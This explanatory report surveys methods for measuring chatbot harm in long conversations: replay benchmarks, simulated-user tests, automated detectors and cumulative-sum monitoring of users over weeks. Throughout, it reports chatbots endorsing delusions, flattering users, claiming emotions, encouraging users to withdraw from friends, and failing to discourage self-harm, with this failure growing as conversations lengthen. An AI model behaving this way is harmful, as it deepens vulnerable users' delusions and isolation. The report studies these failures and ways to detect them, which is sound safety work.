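| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 50.2 | 59.2 | 37.4 | 14.9 |
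| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 66.2 | 71.9 | 37.4 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0 | 10.9 | 10.7 | 5.7 | 3.6 |
| Original chatbots | 85.4 | 81.1 | 90.8 | 28.0 | 19.1 |

The models rank differently depending on the behaviour measured. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, rarely endorsed a delusion but discouraged self-harm in only 5.7% of its replies. Outside the GPT-5.4 family, no model discouraged violence in more than 21% of replies. Newer and larger models were not always better. Within the GPT line, the average for delusional behaviour rose from 32.3% in GPT-4 Turbo to about 50% in GPT-4o, then fell to 15.6% in GPT-5.4. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better than GPT-5.4, at 11.2%. Letting GPT-5.4 reason at length before replying made no statistically clear difference.

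Every model did better than the original chatbots on the four groups of undesirable behaviour. This is weak evidence of progress, because GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, also did better. On delusional behaviour, the original replies scored 86.2% and the rerun scored 50.3%. Part of the drop is a selection effect, because the researchers chose windows where the chatbot had behaved badly, and a second attempt at the same messages would often turn out less bad by chance. The original product may also have had instructions, memories or other context that the test lacks, in which case the test underestimates how badly models behave in real use.

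Some codes also count replies that most people would welcome. GPT-5.4 gave "positive affirmation" in 61.7% of the replies scored for it, and one published example of this behaviour is a reply congratulating someone on 30 days of sobriety. The "discourages self-harm" score uses histories in which suicidal intent appears somewhere, but it counts every reply in them, so some apparent failures may be replies to messages about something else.

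### Why the tested model never sees its own replies

In a log, the user wrote each reply in response to the original chatbot, so it might make no sense after a different message. If a new model had urged Maya to ring her friend in week three, it would no longer fit for her to agree in her next recorded message that she owes nobody her energy. Keeping the log fixed avoids this mismatch and makes the comparison fairer by giving every model the same input.

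However, each score describes only one reply in a conversation that another chatbot shaped. Because the test starts in the middle of a delusional spiral, a model gets no credit if it would have prevented the spiral by challenging the delusion on the first day. The test also misses gradual drift caused by a model's own replies, since it discards those replies. It doesn't show whether the user would have calmed down, argued or left. Moore and colleagues add that the old chatbot's messages may push a model into a state it would never reach in a normal conversation.

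Replay closely matches what happens when one model continues a conversation that another began. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains that the company now re-routes sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. A replay test measures how well the safer model responds to a history it did not write.

### Adding earlier messages

A researcher can test whether length itself is a problem by keeping the final stretch of a conversation fixed and varying how much of the earlier conversation comes before it. Moore and colleagues did this with GPT-5.4, including up to 400 earlier messages. With 350 included, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

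The true effect of length could be smaller or larger. At each length, the researchers kept only the replies that had that many earlier messages, so the 41.1% comes from people with very long conversations, who may be harder to help at any length. The 30.0% matches GPT-5.4's result on the full set. Only six people supplied the histories for this behaviour. For delusional behaviour and for discouraging violence, the researchers also ran the analysis on the same histories at every length, but they report no such check for self-harm.

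A second analysis gives better support for an effect of length. Long histories from a delusional spiral contain many bad replies, which a model might imitate, so Moore and colleagues held constant the share of earlier replies that showed the behaviour being measured. Each additional 100 messages still raised relationship behaviour by about 6 percentage points and delusional behaviour by about 4, and lowered discouragement of harm by about 4. Sycophancy and facilitating harm showed no clear change. Even 350 extra messages are less than 2% of the average participant's history, and the data don't show whether the trend continues beyond 400 messages.

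An earlier study, *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026), found that context affects models differently. The researchers tested five models on one simulated conversation about the belief that reality is a computer simulation. They compared replies at the first message, after 50 turns and after all 116, according to 404 Media. GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini had higher risk scores and lower safety scores than the newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticises the study for testing few models, controlling the script loosely and leaving out delusions about the AI itself. Using only one conversation is another weakness, since a different delusion might have produced a different ranking.

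Another test of long conversations covers users who deliberately seek harmful content, but its scoring method would also suit ordinary use. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had a safety classifier label every reply as safe or unsafe, including those after the first unsafe one. They calculated the share of safe replies at each turn. Across three open models and two topics, the share was 85–100% at the first reply, 38–61% by turn 11 and 15–44% by turn 101.

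A test that stopped at the first unsafe reply, or that reported one average for the whole conversation, would have missed the continuing decline. Salmani and Lewis also found that the replies kept getting worse at times when the classifier rated the user's messages as safer. This suggests that the replies depend on the accumulated history as well as the latest message, though a message that a classifier rates as safe may still have a harmful aim. The percentages are weak evidence about someone like Maya, who isn't trying to get anything forbidden out of the chatbot.

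### Letting a second model play the user

In a simulated conversation, the user's messages can change in response to the tested model's replies. A researcher writes a persona, such as a lonely person who has started to suspect that the chatbot is conscious, and instructs a second language model to play that person. The second model writes the first message, and the two models take turns for a set number of exchanges. A judge scores each of the tested model's replies. If the chatbot encourages the simulated user to ring a friend, the user can agree, refuse or change the subject.

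Sam Paech's Spiral-Bench was an early test of this kind for delusions. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, by Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, explains that the test runs 30 opening prompts for 20 exchanges each, with the open model Kimi K2 playing the user. GPT-5 grades each reply on nine criteria, such as pushback, delusion reinforcement and referral to help. In the first results, from August 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored above 86 on a safety scale from 0 to 100 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4, according to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*.

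Kirgis and colleagues reran 14 of the prompts on two ChatGPT models and had research assistants grade the replies. In the chat app, GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred the user to outside help about equally often overall, but GPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth exchange and then declined, while GPT-5's increased as the conversation went on. A developer who looked only at the totals would have missed that GPT-4o made fewer referrals as the user's delusion developed.

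Someone with a delusion is often distressed too, so a chatbot's poor reply could be a response to either. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) uses paired conversations to separate the two. Its 30 personas were based on 40 reported cases, and each persona had two versions, one with a delusion and one with the distress alone. Over 16 exchanges, the simulated user moved from casual talk through mild and moderate distress to thoughts of self-harm or of harming others. Testing six models with several variations of the instructions produced 4,200 conversations.

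A judge scored whether each reply confirmed the delusion, whether it enabled harm, and whether it pointed the user to help. These three measures come from *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), an earlier benchmark with scripted users. The judge's agreement with human annotators was between 0.72 and 0.82 (1 is perfect), far higher than in DelusionEval.

When users had a delusion, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed it to some degree in fewer than 5% of replies. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41%, and three smaller open models did so in 53–61%. In the last four exchanges, when the user was in most danger, the open model OLMo-3-7B pointed users to help in 37.2% of replies if they had distress alone, but in 8.3% if they also had a delusion.

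OLMo-3-7B did detect the distress. When the researchers instructed the models to rate the user's distress before replying, every model gave nearly the same ratings with and without the delusion. A test that measures only whether a model detects distress would therefore miss the failure.

The result most relevant to accumulated harm is that, in the delusional conversations, longer runs of replies accepting the user's premise went with fewer referrals to help (a correlation of −0.44, on a scale from −1 to 1). In the distress-only conversations, longer runs went with slightly more referrals (+0.26). Aquilina and colleagues suggest that each unchallenged premise makes it harder for the model to object later, which they call "narrative debt". The correlation fits that idea but doesn't prove it, since a model that is bad at challenging delusions would both accept more premises and offer less help.

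Developers can also use simulation to test remedies. Instructing a model to check for delusional beliefs and then plan its response reduced confirmation of delusions, but instructing it to assess distress did not. The models were often poor at checking for delusional beliefs. OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of delusional messages, and Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of the messages that showed distress but not delusion. *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports that giving the chatbot a running score of the delusion-related language in the user's messages substantially weakened the escalation.

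**SIM-VAIL.** Chatbots might also worsen conditions other than delusions. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six aims, such as seeking reassurance or becoming dependent on the chatbot. They ran each of the 30 combinations three times with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. According to the University of Oxford, the study appeared in *Nature Medicine*.

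Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated the user, and a judge scored each reply for concerning behaviour from 1 to 10. A conversation ended after ten exchanges, or earlier if the simulated user decided that the chatbot had failed. Scores rose as conversations went on, fastest for mania and psychosis. The conversations followed four patterns: low risk throughout, gradual escalation, early escalation, and a rise followed by recovery. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the chatbots tested and had the lowest average score, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02, while Grok 4 scored worst.

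Claude models acted as user, judge and test subject, which may have favored Claude Sonnet 4.5. When GPT-5 replaced them as user and judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score rose to 1.9. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that shared origins don't explain its lead, but they compare the 1.9 with scores the other chatbots got when Claude models were the user and judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably does belong near the top, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

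Weilnhammer and colleagues also tested whether one bad reply leads to others. They replaced the first reply in a conversation to score at least 7 with a safer version, then let the conversation continue. Over the next five exchanges, the chatbot's scores averaged about 0.4 points lower than in the same conversation without the replacement, and the benefit showed no clear sign of fading. The effect is small, but the two versions share the same history up to the changed reply, so the comparison is better evidence than a correlation would be that early replies influence later ones.

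### What OpenAI's 95% figure covers

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions. For example, it said ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but give an answer that violates the safeguards after many messages over a long period. Two months later, OpenAI estimated in its post on sensitive conversations that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability in longer conversations".

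The two statements are compatible, but the figure covers only a small part of the problem. The chart's caption describes a test of challenging long conversations "asking for instructions for self-harm or suicide", so the figure doesn't measure delusions or emotional reliance. A model can refuse every such request and still agree that a user's neighbours are spying on him, or thank Maya for preferring it to her friends.

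OpenAI based the test conversations on real scenarios and chose ones where a model was likely to fail, so a score of 95% is more impressive than it would be on typical conversations. However, the post doesn't say how many conversations there were or how long they ran, and it doesn't define "reliability". The score could mean that 95% of conversations contained no unsafe reply, which would be a strong result, or that 95% of individual replies were safe, in which case a conversation with 100 replies would contain about five unsafe ones on average.

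OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on the same day, gives scores for more topics. Between the August and October versions of the model, the share of acceptable replies rose from 50.7% to 97.6% on emotional reliance, from 27.3% to 92.6% on signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, and from 80.5% to 89.0% on requests for self-harm instructions. OpenAI built the first two tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August scores on them were bound to be low. The addendum doesn't score long conversations separately, so readers can't tell whether the improvement on delusions or reliance lasts beyond the early messages.

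### How well the tests match real use

Twenty-seven clinicians rated SIM-VAIL's exchanges between simulated users and chatbots for realism, giving an average of 4.15 out of 5 and judging only 1% clearly artificial. This shows that the messages look plausible, but not that a person with mania would respond to the chatbot's replies in the same way over a longer period.

The instructions to the simulated users also limit what the results can show. SIM-VAIL instructs the simulated user to plan messages likely to make the chatbot fail, so part of the rise in risk may come from growing pressure rather than accumulated history. Lost in Delusion sets the simulated user's distress on a timetable, with a crisis in the last four exchanges however well the chatbot has responded, so the test measures how a model handles deterioration but not whether the model causes or prevents it.

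Results can also depend on the simulated user's persona. Tim Hua's *AI Induced Psychosis* (2025) found that Claude 4 Sonnet did poorly on Spiral-Bench but quite well with a different set of personas. Developers could check their simulated users against real logs by giving the simulator the first half of a conversation and comparing its messages with what the person wrote next. This would at least show whether simulated users escalate too quickly or give in too easily.

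Simulated conversations can represent the passage of time very unrealistically. In one conversation from the study by Kirgis and colleagues, ChatGPT repeatedly urged the simulated user to get help. The user then reported calling a crisis line, riding in an ambulance and arriving at the hospital, all while continuing to chat. ChatGPT responded positively and went along with it.

Over a month, a real user's sleep and social life can change, and the user can think about a conversation the next day at work. A simulated user has no life outside the chat unless someone writes one for it. Aquilina and colleagues varied how quickly distress grew and found almost no effect on the average outcome, but they set the pace by the number of exchanges, not days.

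None of the four main tests carries memory from one session to another. A more realistic test would spread a simulated user's conversations over dated sessions, let the product store and retrieve its notes between them, and include events such as a missed shift or an unanswered call. It would show whether a model detects that Maya has mentioned her friend less each week. It still couldn't measure loneliness or lost sleep, because the simulated user is a language model and experiences neither.

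An automated judge can agree with human raters as well as they agree with each other and still be unreliable, because the humans often disagree. In SIM-VAIL, the correlation between a clinician annotator's ratings and the judge's was 0.49, slightly higher than the 0.41 between two annotators. OpenAI's clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable in 71–77% of cases. Scores from such tests are better for comparing models than for estimating how often a model fails, and even comparisons can be misleading if a judge prefers one model's style.

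A model that scores well on safety may still dismiss users' feelings. In Lost in Delusion, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 were about equally safe, but Haiku was more dismissive (0.71 against 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 2). A distressed person who feels dismissed may stop talking to the chatbot or move to one that is more agreeable and less safe.

Developers and researchers usually test a model through its API, the interface that lets other programs send it messages, while most people use an app with its own instructions and filters. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much undesirable behaviour through the API as in the ChatGPT app, and that it referred users to help 40 times as often in the app. For GPT-5 the difference was smaller, and the app did worse. No simple correction can therefore turn API results into app results.

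A model's behaviour can change without notice even through the same interface. In August 2025, the chat version of GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much undesirable as desirable behaviour through the API. In October, the same endpoint showed the reverse. This change was an improvement, but an equally large one could make a model worse after it had passed its tests. Providers can guard against this by rerunning a fixed set of conversations after every update. In DelusionEval, a standard run cost between $34 and $228 per model, including the judge, which a large provider could easily afford each time.

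## How are a chatbot's replies scored automatically for signs of risk?

A developer defines each risky behaviour and runs a program that flags the replies that fit the definition. The program can be a small classifier, an LLM judge, or one followed by the other. A detector from Microsoft found about three-quarters of the replies that a human annotator had flagged. However, it scores one reply at a time, and nobody has shown that its flags predict harm.

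### Whose messages to score

The developer first has to decide whether to score the user's messages, the chatbot's replies or both. Only scoring both would cover Maya's remark that nobody rings any more and the chatbot's remark about enjoying their evenings.

The main argument for scoring replies is that the developer can change them. If a new model often tells users it misses them, the developer can retrain it. Akpinar and colleagues, who built the Microsoft detector, add that scoring replies reduces the need for people to label users' most sensitive messages.

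The same reply can be harmless to one user and dangerous to another, and often only the user's messages show which. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) says that an ordinary request can mean something very different after earlier signs of distress. For example, a request for help with a letter to one's children reads differently if the user wrote about wanting to die an hour before. User messages can also reveal a plan to hurt someone else, and OpenAI sends these conversations to human reviewers.

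User messages seem harder to score, though. In *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), a language model labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion. Its precision was 0.75 for chatbot messages and 0.67 for user messages, with recall of about 0.8 for both. The human raters also agreed less about user messages (a kappa of 0.53, against 0.60 for chatbot messages). One likely reason is that chatbots write in full, explicit sentences, while people joke, abbreviate and leave things out.

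### The eight behaviours in the Microsoft study

Akpinar and colleagues chose behaviours that could plausibly lead to psychological harm, that they could define narrowly, and that a reader can recognise in a single reply.

| Behaviour | Example that counts | Example that does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming consciousness | Saying it wants to keep existing | Summarising a debate about consciousness |
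| Claiming human experience | Recalling its childhood | Telling a clearly framed illustrative story |
| Claiming a physical body | Saying its hand is on the user's back | Saying it searched the web |
| Claiming emotions | Saying it misses the user | Saying it is happy to help |
| Reinforcing attachment | Asking the user to stay because it would be lonely | Offering to continue later |
| Encouraging the user to replace people | Saying the user is better off with it than with friends | Saying it can complement other support |
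| Promising unconditional agreement | Promising never to question the user's decisions | Supporting one particular decision |
| Encouraging privacy violations | Explaining how to track someone secretly | Helping a parent with a device the child knows about |

Requiring each sign of risk to be identifiable from a single reply makes the detector practical, but it leaves out much of what makes harm build up. If the chatbot tells Maya that it is fine to stay in when she is tired, the reply matches none of the eight definitions, however often the chatbot repeats it. A reply telling her that she doesn't owe anyone her energy probably doesn't match either. Even a perfect detector might flag only a handful of the fifty replies that supported her withdrawal.

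### Training and testing the detector

Few labelled examples of these behaviours existed, so Akpinar and colleagues generated their own. For each behaviour, a GPT-5.4 model wrote 700 single prompts and 300 longer scenarios of up to six turns, all designed to provoke it. They gave these to models from several companies and collected 47,062 usable replies. An LLM judge then checked each reply against all eight definitions three times, and the majority vote decided the label.

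Of the resulting 373,873 labels, 2.7% were positive. Each prompt targeted one of the eight behaviours, so only 12.5% would have been positive even if every prompt had worked as intended.

One human annotator checked 2,959 of the judge's labels, covering 644 replies, and agreed with 92.4% of them. Agreement for individual behaviours ranged from 83.1% to 98.9%. The researchers used most of these replies to tune the detector and kept 30%, or roughly 190, for the final test. The main results therefore depend on one person's judgement of a small sample, with very few examples of the rarer behaviours.

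The detector, which they call a cascade, works in two stages:

1. An embedding model turns the reply into a list of 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning. Eight simple classifiers, one for each behaviour, use the numbers to estimate how likely the reply is to show that behaviour. The researchers set the thresholds low enough to catch at least 90% of real instances in the tuning data, accepting many false alarms.
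2. The LLM judge examines only the likely cases. The cascade flags a reply if the classifier and the judge both find the behaviour.

On the final test, the cascade had a precision of 0.86, a recall of 0.76 and an F1 of 0.79. F1 combines precision and recall into one score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is low when either precision or recall is low. With perfect precision and a recall of 0.10, for example, F1 is 0.18, while the ordinary average is 0.55. The cascade's precision and recall give an F1 of 0.81. The published figure is 0.79 because Akpinar and colleagues calculated F1 separately for each of the eight behaviours and then averaged the scores.

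The judge alone reached an F1 of 0.77 and the simple classifiers alone reached 0.74. With about 190 test replies, the cascade's lead over the judge could easily be due to chance. Its clearer advantage is that it needed 73% fewer judge calls.

All versions of the detector did worst on claims of emotion, with F1 scores between 0.53 and 0.58. This weakness matters for detecting emotional reliance, because the chatbot's remark about enjoying the evenings with Maya falls somewhere between a polite "happy to help" and a claim to have feelings.

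### How the detector did on real conversations

Akpinar and colleagues then applied the detector to three collections of real conversations. None had labels for the eight behaviours, so the researchers checked samples of the flags by hand where they could. These checks can estimate precision but not recall.

WildChat, a large public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, is the closest of the three to ordinary use. The cascade flagged at least one behaviour in 1.5% of 10,066 replies. Because the classifiers ruled out nearly everything, the cascade needed 97.1% fewer judge calls than using the judge alone. A reduction that large could let a large provider score all its traffic instead of only a sample.

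The 1.5% figure is doubtful. The cascade flags a reply only if the judge agrees, so it should not flag more replies than the judge does alone, yet the judge alone flagged only 0.4%. The judge's votes vary somewhat from run to run, but that is unlikely to explain a nearly fourfold difference. Akpinar and colleagues also do not report precision for WildChat, where even a low rate of false alarms could account for most of the flags.

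In DelusionEval, the cascade flagged 14.9% of 6,237 replies, while the classifiers alone flagged 37.8%. A working detector should flag a much higher share of replies in DelusionEval than in WildChat, because Moore and colleagues selected the DelusionEval conversations for bad behaviour. In a smaller public sample from the same research, 96.6% of the cascade's flags were correct, compared with 65.6% of the classifiers' flags.

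Precision was lower on conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot. *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) contains 2,123 excerpts from these conversations that users had posted on Reddit as screenshots, mostly ones that several language models had marked as unsafe. Akpinar and colleagues checked 100 flags on these excerpts and estimated a precision of 76.3% for the cascade and 38.1% for the classifiers alone. Both figures are uncertain because so few flags were checked.

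**Role-play.** Replika users often act out scenes in which the chatbot describes its own actions, such as hugging the user, between asterisks. The judge working alone flagged 26.7% of Replika's replies for claiming a physical body. Of those, 77.1% contained such stage directions, compared with 25.1% of the other replies. The classifiers flagged far fewer replies, possibly because Akpinar and colleagues had excluded role-play requests from the training data.

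It isn't clear whether a detector should flag role-play. Most people who act out a hug with a chatbot know that the hug isn't real, so flagging every such scene would overwhelm reviewers with harmless cases. But one participant in the chat-log study began by writing fiction and came to believe that a character was sentient. A detector that ignored role-play could miss the start of a case like that.

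Showing the detector the earlier conversation could help, since the user may have set up the scene many messages before. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a detector that reads the conversation as well as the latest reply. They simulated conversations with AI companions and had a judge find the first unsafe reply in each conversation that turned unsafe. The conversation before that reply became a safe training example, and the same conversation with the reply added became an unsafe one.

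This detector had an F1 of 0.68, against 0.37 for a general-purpose safety model given the same policy. These scores aren't comparable with Microsoft's because the categories and conversations differ. The training method assumes that a bad conversation has a first bad reply, but Maya's conversations may not contain one.

### Flags that come in runs

A single flag means little, so Akpinar and colleagues checked whether flags cluster in 705 conversations from DelusionEval. For each behaviour except privacy violations, which were too rare, they compared how often the cascade flagged replies overall with how often it flagged the reply right after a flagged one. The rate after a flagged reply was 3.6 times the overall rate for claims of emotion and 7.3 times for reinforcing attachment, with the other behaviours in between. For example, if the cascade flagged attachment in 2% of all replies, it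 would flag it in about 15% of the replies that came right after a flagged one.

Clustering could help a provider find the conversations that most need attention, but it doesn't show that a chatbot's behaviour is getting worse. Suppose one conversation in five has flags on 20% of its replies, scattered at random, and the rest have none. The overall rate is 4%, but the rate after a flagged reply is 20%, five times as high, even though nothing has escalated. False alarms can cluster as well, because a judge that misreads one stage direction will probably misread the next. The conversations are also short extracts, so they can't show whether the behaviour persists for weeks.

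The clusters aren't evidence of harm either, because the analysis doesn't compare users who received many flagged replies with similar users who received few, or follow what happened to either group. Akpinar and colleagues say the most important next step is to link the flags to separately measured outcomes, and they warn against using flags to judge individual users. A provider could still use clusters to choose conversations for closer review, or add up flags over a longer period.

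### The OpenAI and MIT classifiers

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues at OpenAI and MIT scored both users' messages and the chatbot's replies in live ChatGPT conversations. They used 25 classifiers, each a written question that a language model answers with yes, no or unsure.

Five broad classifiers check a whole conversation for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem issues or dependence. If one gives a positive result, the system runs the related narrower classifiers. Twelve of the narrower classifiers cover the user's messages, such as whether the user prefers the chatbot to people. Six cover the chatbot's messages, such as whether it uses pet names, and two cover exchanges between them, such as whether either side asks for or accepts a title like "girlfriend".

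Phang and colleagues ran the classifiers on over 3 million conversations in ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode. To protect privacy, nobody read the conversations, and the system stored only the labels. The researchers had tested each classifier on a small set of internal examples, so they treat the results as a broad description of use, not as reliable judgements about individual conversations.

The signals were concentrated among a few people. The researchers studied about 6,000 heavy users, each of whom had ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day. For most classifiers, most of these users had positive results in fewer than 1% of their conversations, or in none. The top tenth had them regularly, and a few people had them in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users would hide this group, which is probably much less than a tenth of all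 ChatGPT users because the people studied were selected for heavy use.

Most heavy users' rates of positive labels stayed level or fell over time, but a small group's rose. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the chatbot or something else in those people's lives caused the increase. People who said in a survey that they considered ChatGPT a friend had higher rates, which suggests that the labels capture something real, though only about 400 people had both survey answers and suitable conversations.

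Flag rates can be misleading when a provider compares products. In ordinary use, most classifiers flagged voice conversations 3 to 10 times as often as text ones. But when the researchers randomly assigned people to voice or text in the month-long trial run with MIT, they found no clear evidence that voice made conversations more emotional. People who want emotional conversations probably choose voice.

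In the same trial, an engaging voice led to more flags on the chatbot's messages than a neutral voice did, but there was no matching rise in flags on the users' messages. A provider that scored only the chatbot's replies would have recorded an increase in risk without being able to see that users' messages had changed little.

Long conversations create another bias. In the trial data, a conversation counted as positive if a classifier flagged any message in it. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, and its errors are independent, a 10-message conversation has about a 10% chance of a false flag and a 200-message conversation has about an 87% chance. Phang and colleagues corrected for this by calculating how often a random sample of a fixed number of messages would include a flagged one. The correction lowered the heaviest users' scores relative to other users' scores, but the overall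 pattern remained.

Adler applied classifiers that OpenAI had released from this research to Allan Brooks's transcripts, an extreme case. They flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming Brooks's uniqueness, according to Futurism. It is hard to know how unusual those rates are without the same figures for ordinary conversations.

### How human disagreement limits the scores

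Precision and recall depend on someone's judgement of which cases are real, and OpenAI's clinicians agreed with each other in only 71–77% of cases. A detector that copied one clinician perfectly would therefore appear to be right only 71–77% of the time when scored against another clinician's labels. A detector that scored 95% against one clinician might only have learned that person's preferences.

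The clinicians would also agree on some replies by chance. If each of two clinicians called half of the replies desirable at random, they would agree 50% of the time, and actual agreement of 75% would give a kappa (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance) of 0.50. If each called 80% desirable, chance agreement would be 68%, and the same 75% would give a kappa of only 0.22. OpenAI describes the agreement as "fair" but doesn't say how often its clinicians chose each answer, so its percentages could represent either moderate or weak agreement.

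Taking the majority view of more clinicians helps if their disagreements are random, but the disagreements may not be random. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 replies on eight qualities after a 90-minute session to align their standards. Reliability, the share of variation in the ratings that reflects real differences between replies, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities. Anything below 0.40 counts as poor.

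The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies concerning hallucinations, suicide and self-harm. Interviews showed that they were applying different standards. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies 2 out of 5 for clarity about the limits of AI, because they didn't explicitly remind the user that the chatbot was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy, so an average of their scores reflects neither psychiatrist's standard.

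The low reliability may overstate how much the three psychiatrists disagreed in practice. On replies about suicide, their ratings differed from their average by only about 0.6 points on a five-point scale. When most replies get similar scores, even small differences make reliability look poor. Three psychiatrists are also too few to represent the profession.

More specific questions can produce much better agreement. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians and an LLM judge used a structured guide with items such as whether the chatbot gave a valid 24-hour crisis contact. Reliability between the judge and the clinicians' consensus was 0.81. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), human raters also reached substantial agreement when they applied defined criteria to replies to users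 with symptoms of psychosis.

The Microsoft definitions are similarly specific, so a second annotator might have agreed with the first more often than OpenAI's clinicians agreed with each other. The study had only one annotator, so it couldn't measure agreement. Even with specific definitions, two annotators could easily agree that a reply to Maya contains no claim of emotion but disagree on the harder question of whether it encourages her to withdraw.

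## How can scores be combined over weeks and across separate chats?

A provider can store each user's scores and combine them over many weeks. It can count flags within a fixed period, compare the user's scores with their earlier ones, keep a running total (a cumulative sum), or have a language model read a summary of the whole history. The first three methods use only what the detector has already flagged, so they would probably miss Maya, whose chatbot wrote few sentences that a detector would flag.

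| Method | Finds most easily | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed count in a time window | A sudden burst of flags | A slow rise that stays under the limit |
| Change from the user's own baseline | A clear break from past behaviour | Conversations that were bad from the start |
| Cumulative sum | A small excess that lasts for weeks | Anything the detector doesn't flag |
| Model reading a summary | A pattern across harmless-looking replies | Details that the summary omits or gets wrong |

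### Fixed counts and personal baselines

Instagram uses a fixed count of searches to decide when to alert parents who have turned on its supervision tools. According to Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026), a parent gets an alert after their teenager makes "a few searches within a short period of time" for terms related to suicide or self-harm. Meta doesn't give the exact number or period. It accepts that some alerts will be unnecessary, but notes that too many would make them less useful.

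A rule like this is easy to explain and responds quickly to an acute crisis, but it does badly when risk rises slowly. Suppose a user, Leon, receives about 100 replies a week, and over eight weeks a detector flags 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5 of them. A rule that requires 6 flags in one week never fires, even though the weekly number has risen fivefold. A longer window helps, since a rule that requires 14 flags in four weeks fires in week 7. But a user who gets 3 flags every week for a year would never trigger it.

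The provider could instead compare Leon's weekly flags with his own earlier average. He averages 1.7 flags a week over the first three weeks, so if the rule is to alert when a week's flags reach double that average, it alerts in week 6. This approach also suits people who write fiction or act out scenes with a chatbot, because they may get many harmless flags every week.

The result depends heavily on the choice of baseline. If the provider keeps the baseline current by comparing each week with the average of the previous four, Leon's flags never reach double the baseline, because it rises along with them. His 5 flags in week 8 are only 1.4 times the recent average of 3.5.

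A personal baseline also fails when the trouble starts on the first day. A rule that treated the opening as normal would find no change in the early-escalation conversations that Weilnhammer and colleagues simulated. To avoid this problem, *Do You Feel Comfortable?* (2025), which proposes a way to track emotional escalation within a conversation, measures both whether the chatbot's replies are moving in a harmful direction and how high the risk is, even if it has stopped rising.

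Mitchell and colleagues suggest estimating how fast a user's behaviour is changing and looking for the point at which the change accelerates. This could in principle give an earlier warning than waiting for the level to double, but it needs frequent and fairly precise measurements, and a rise from 1 flag to 2 could easily be chance.

### The cumulative sum

A cumulative sum adds up how far each week's flags exceed a normal allowance:

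S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is the number of flags per 100 replies in week t, k is the allowance, and S(t) is the running total, which starts at 0. The provider raises an alarm when S reaches a chosen level, h. With k = 2 and h = 5, Leon's eight weeks look like this:

| Week | Flags per 100 replies, x | Excess over k | Running total, S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
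| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 2 | 6 (alarm) |
| 8 | 5 | 3 | 9 |

The alarm comes in week 7, although no single week looks dramatic. The "max" in the formula stops the total from falling below zero. Without it, a user with no flags for a year would have a total of −104, and a new problem would have to make up that deficit before it could raise an alarm.

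*SafeDream* (2026), which applies the same kind of sum to attacks on a model's safeguards, credits the method to Page (1954). It also cites a proof by Moustakides (1986) that the method detects a change with the least possible delay for a given rate of false alarms. The proof assumes that scores are independent and jump from one known pattern to another. Leon's flags rise gradually, and Akpinar and colleagues found that real flags cluster, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to chatbots. The method is still a sensible choice, but a provider would have to test it on real histories.

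The allowance has to be well above a healthy user's normal rate. If harmless flags occurred independently and at random, the settings above would produce a false alarm about once every 1,900 weeks for a user who averaged 1 flag a week, and about once every 20 weeks for a user who averaged 2. People who like role-play might therefore need a higher allowance, which would combine the cumulative sum with a personal baseline.

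Using flags per 100 replies makes light and heavy users comparable, but it hides growth in use. Adam Raine's use allegedly rose several-fold in a few months. If the share of flagged replies had stayed constant, each week would have added the same amount to the cumulative sum, even as he read more and more harmful replies. A provider could run a second cumulative sum on the raw number of flags to detect this.

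### False alarms among 100 million users

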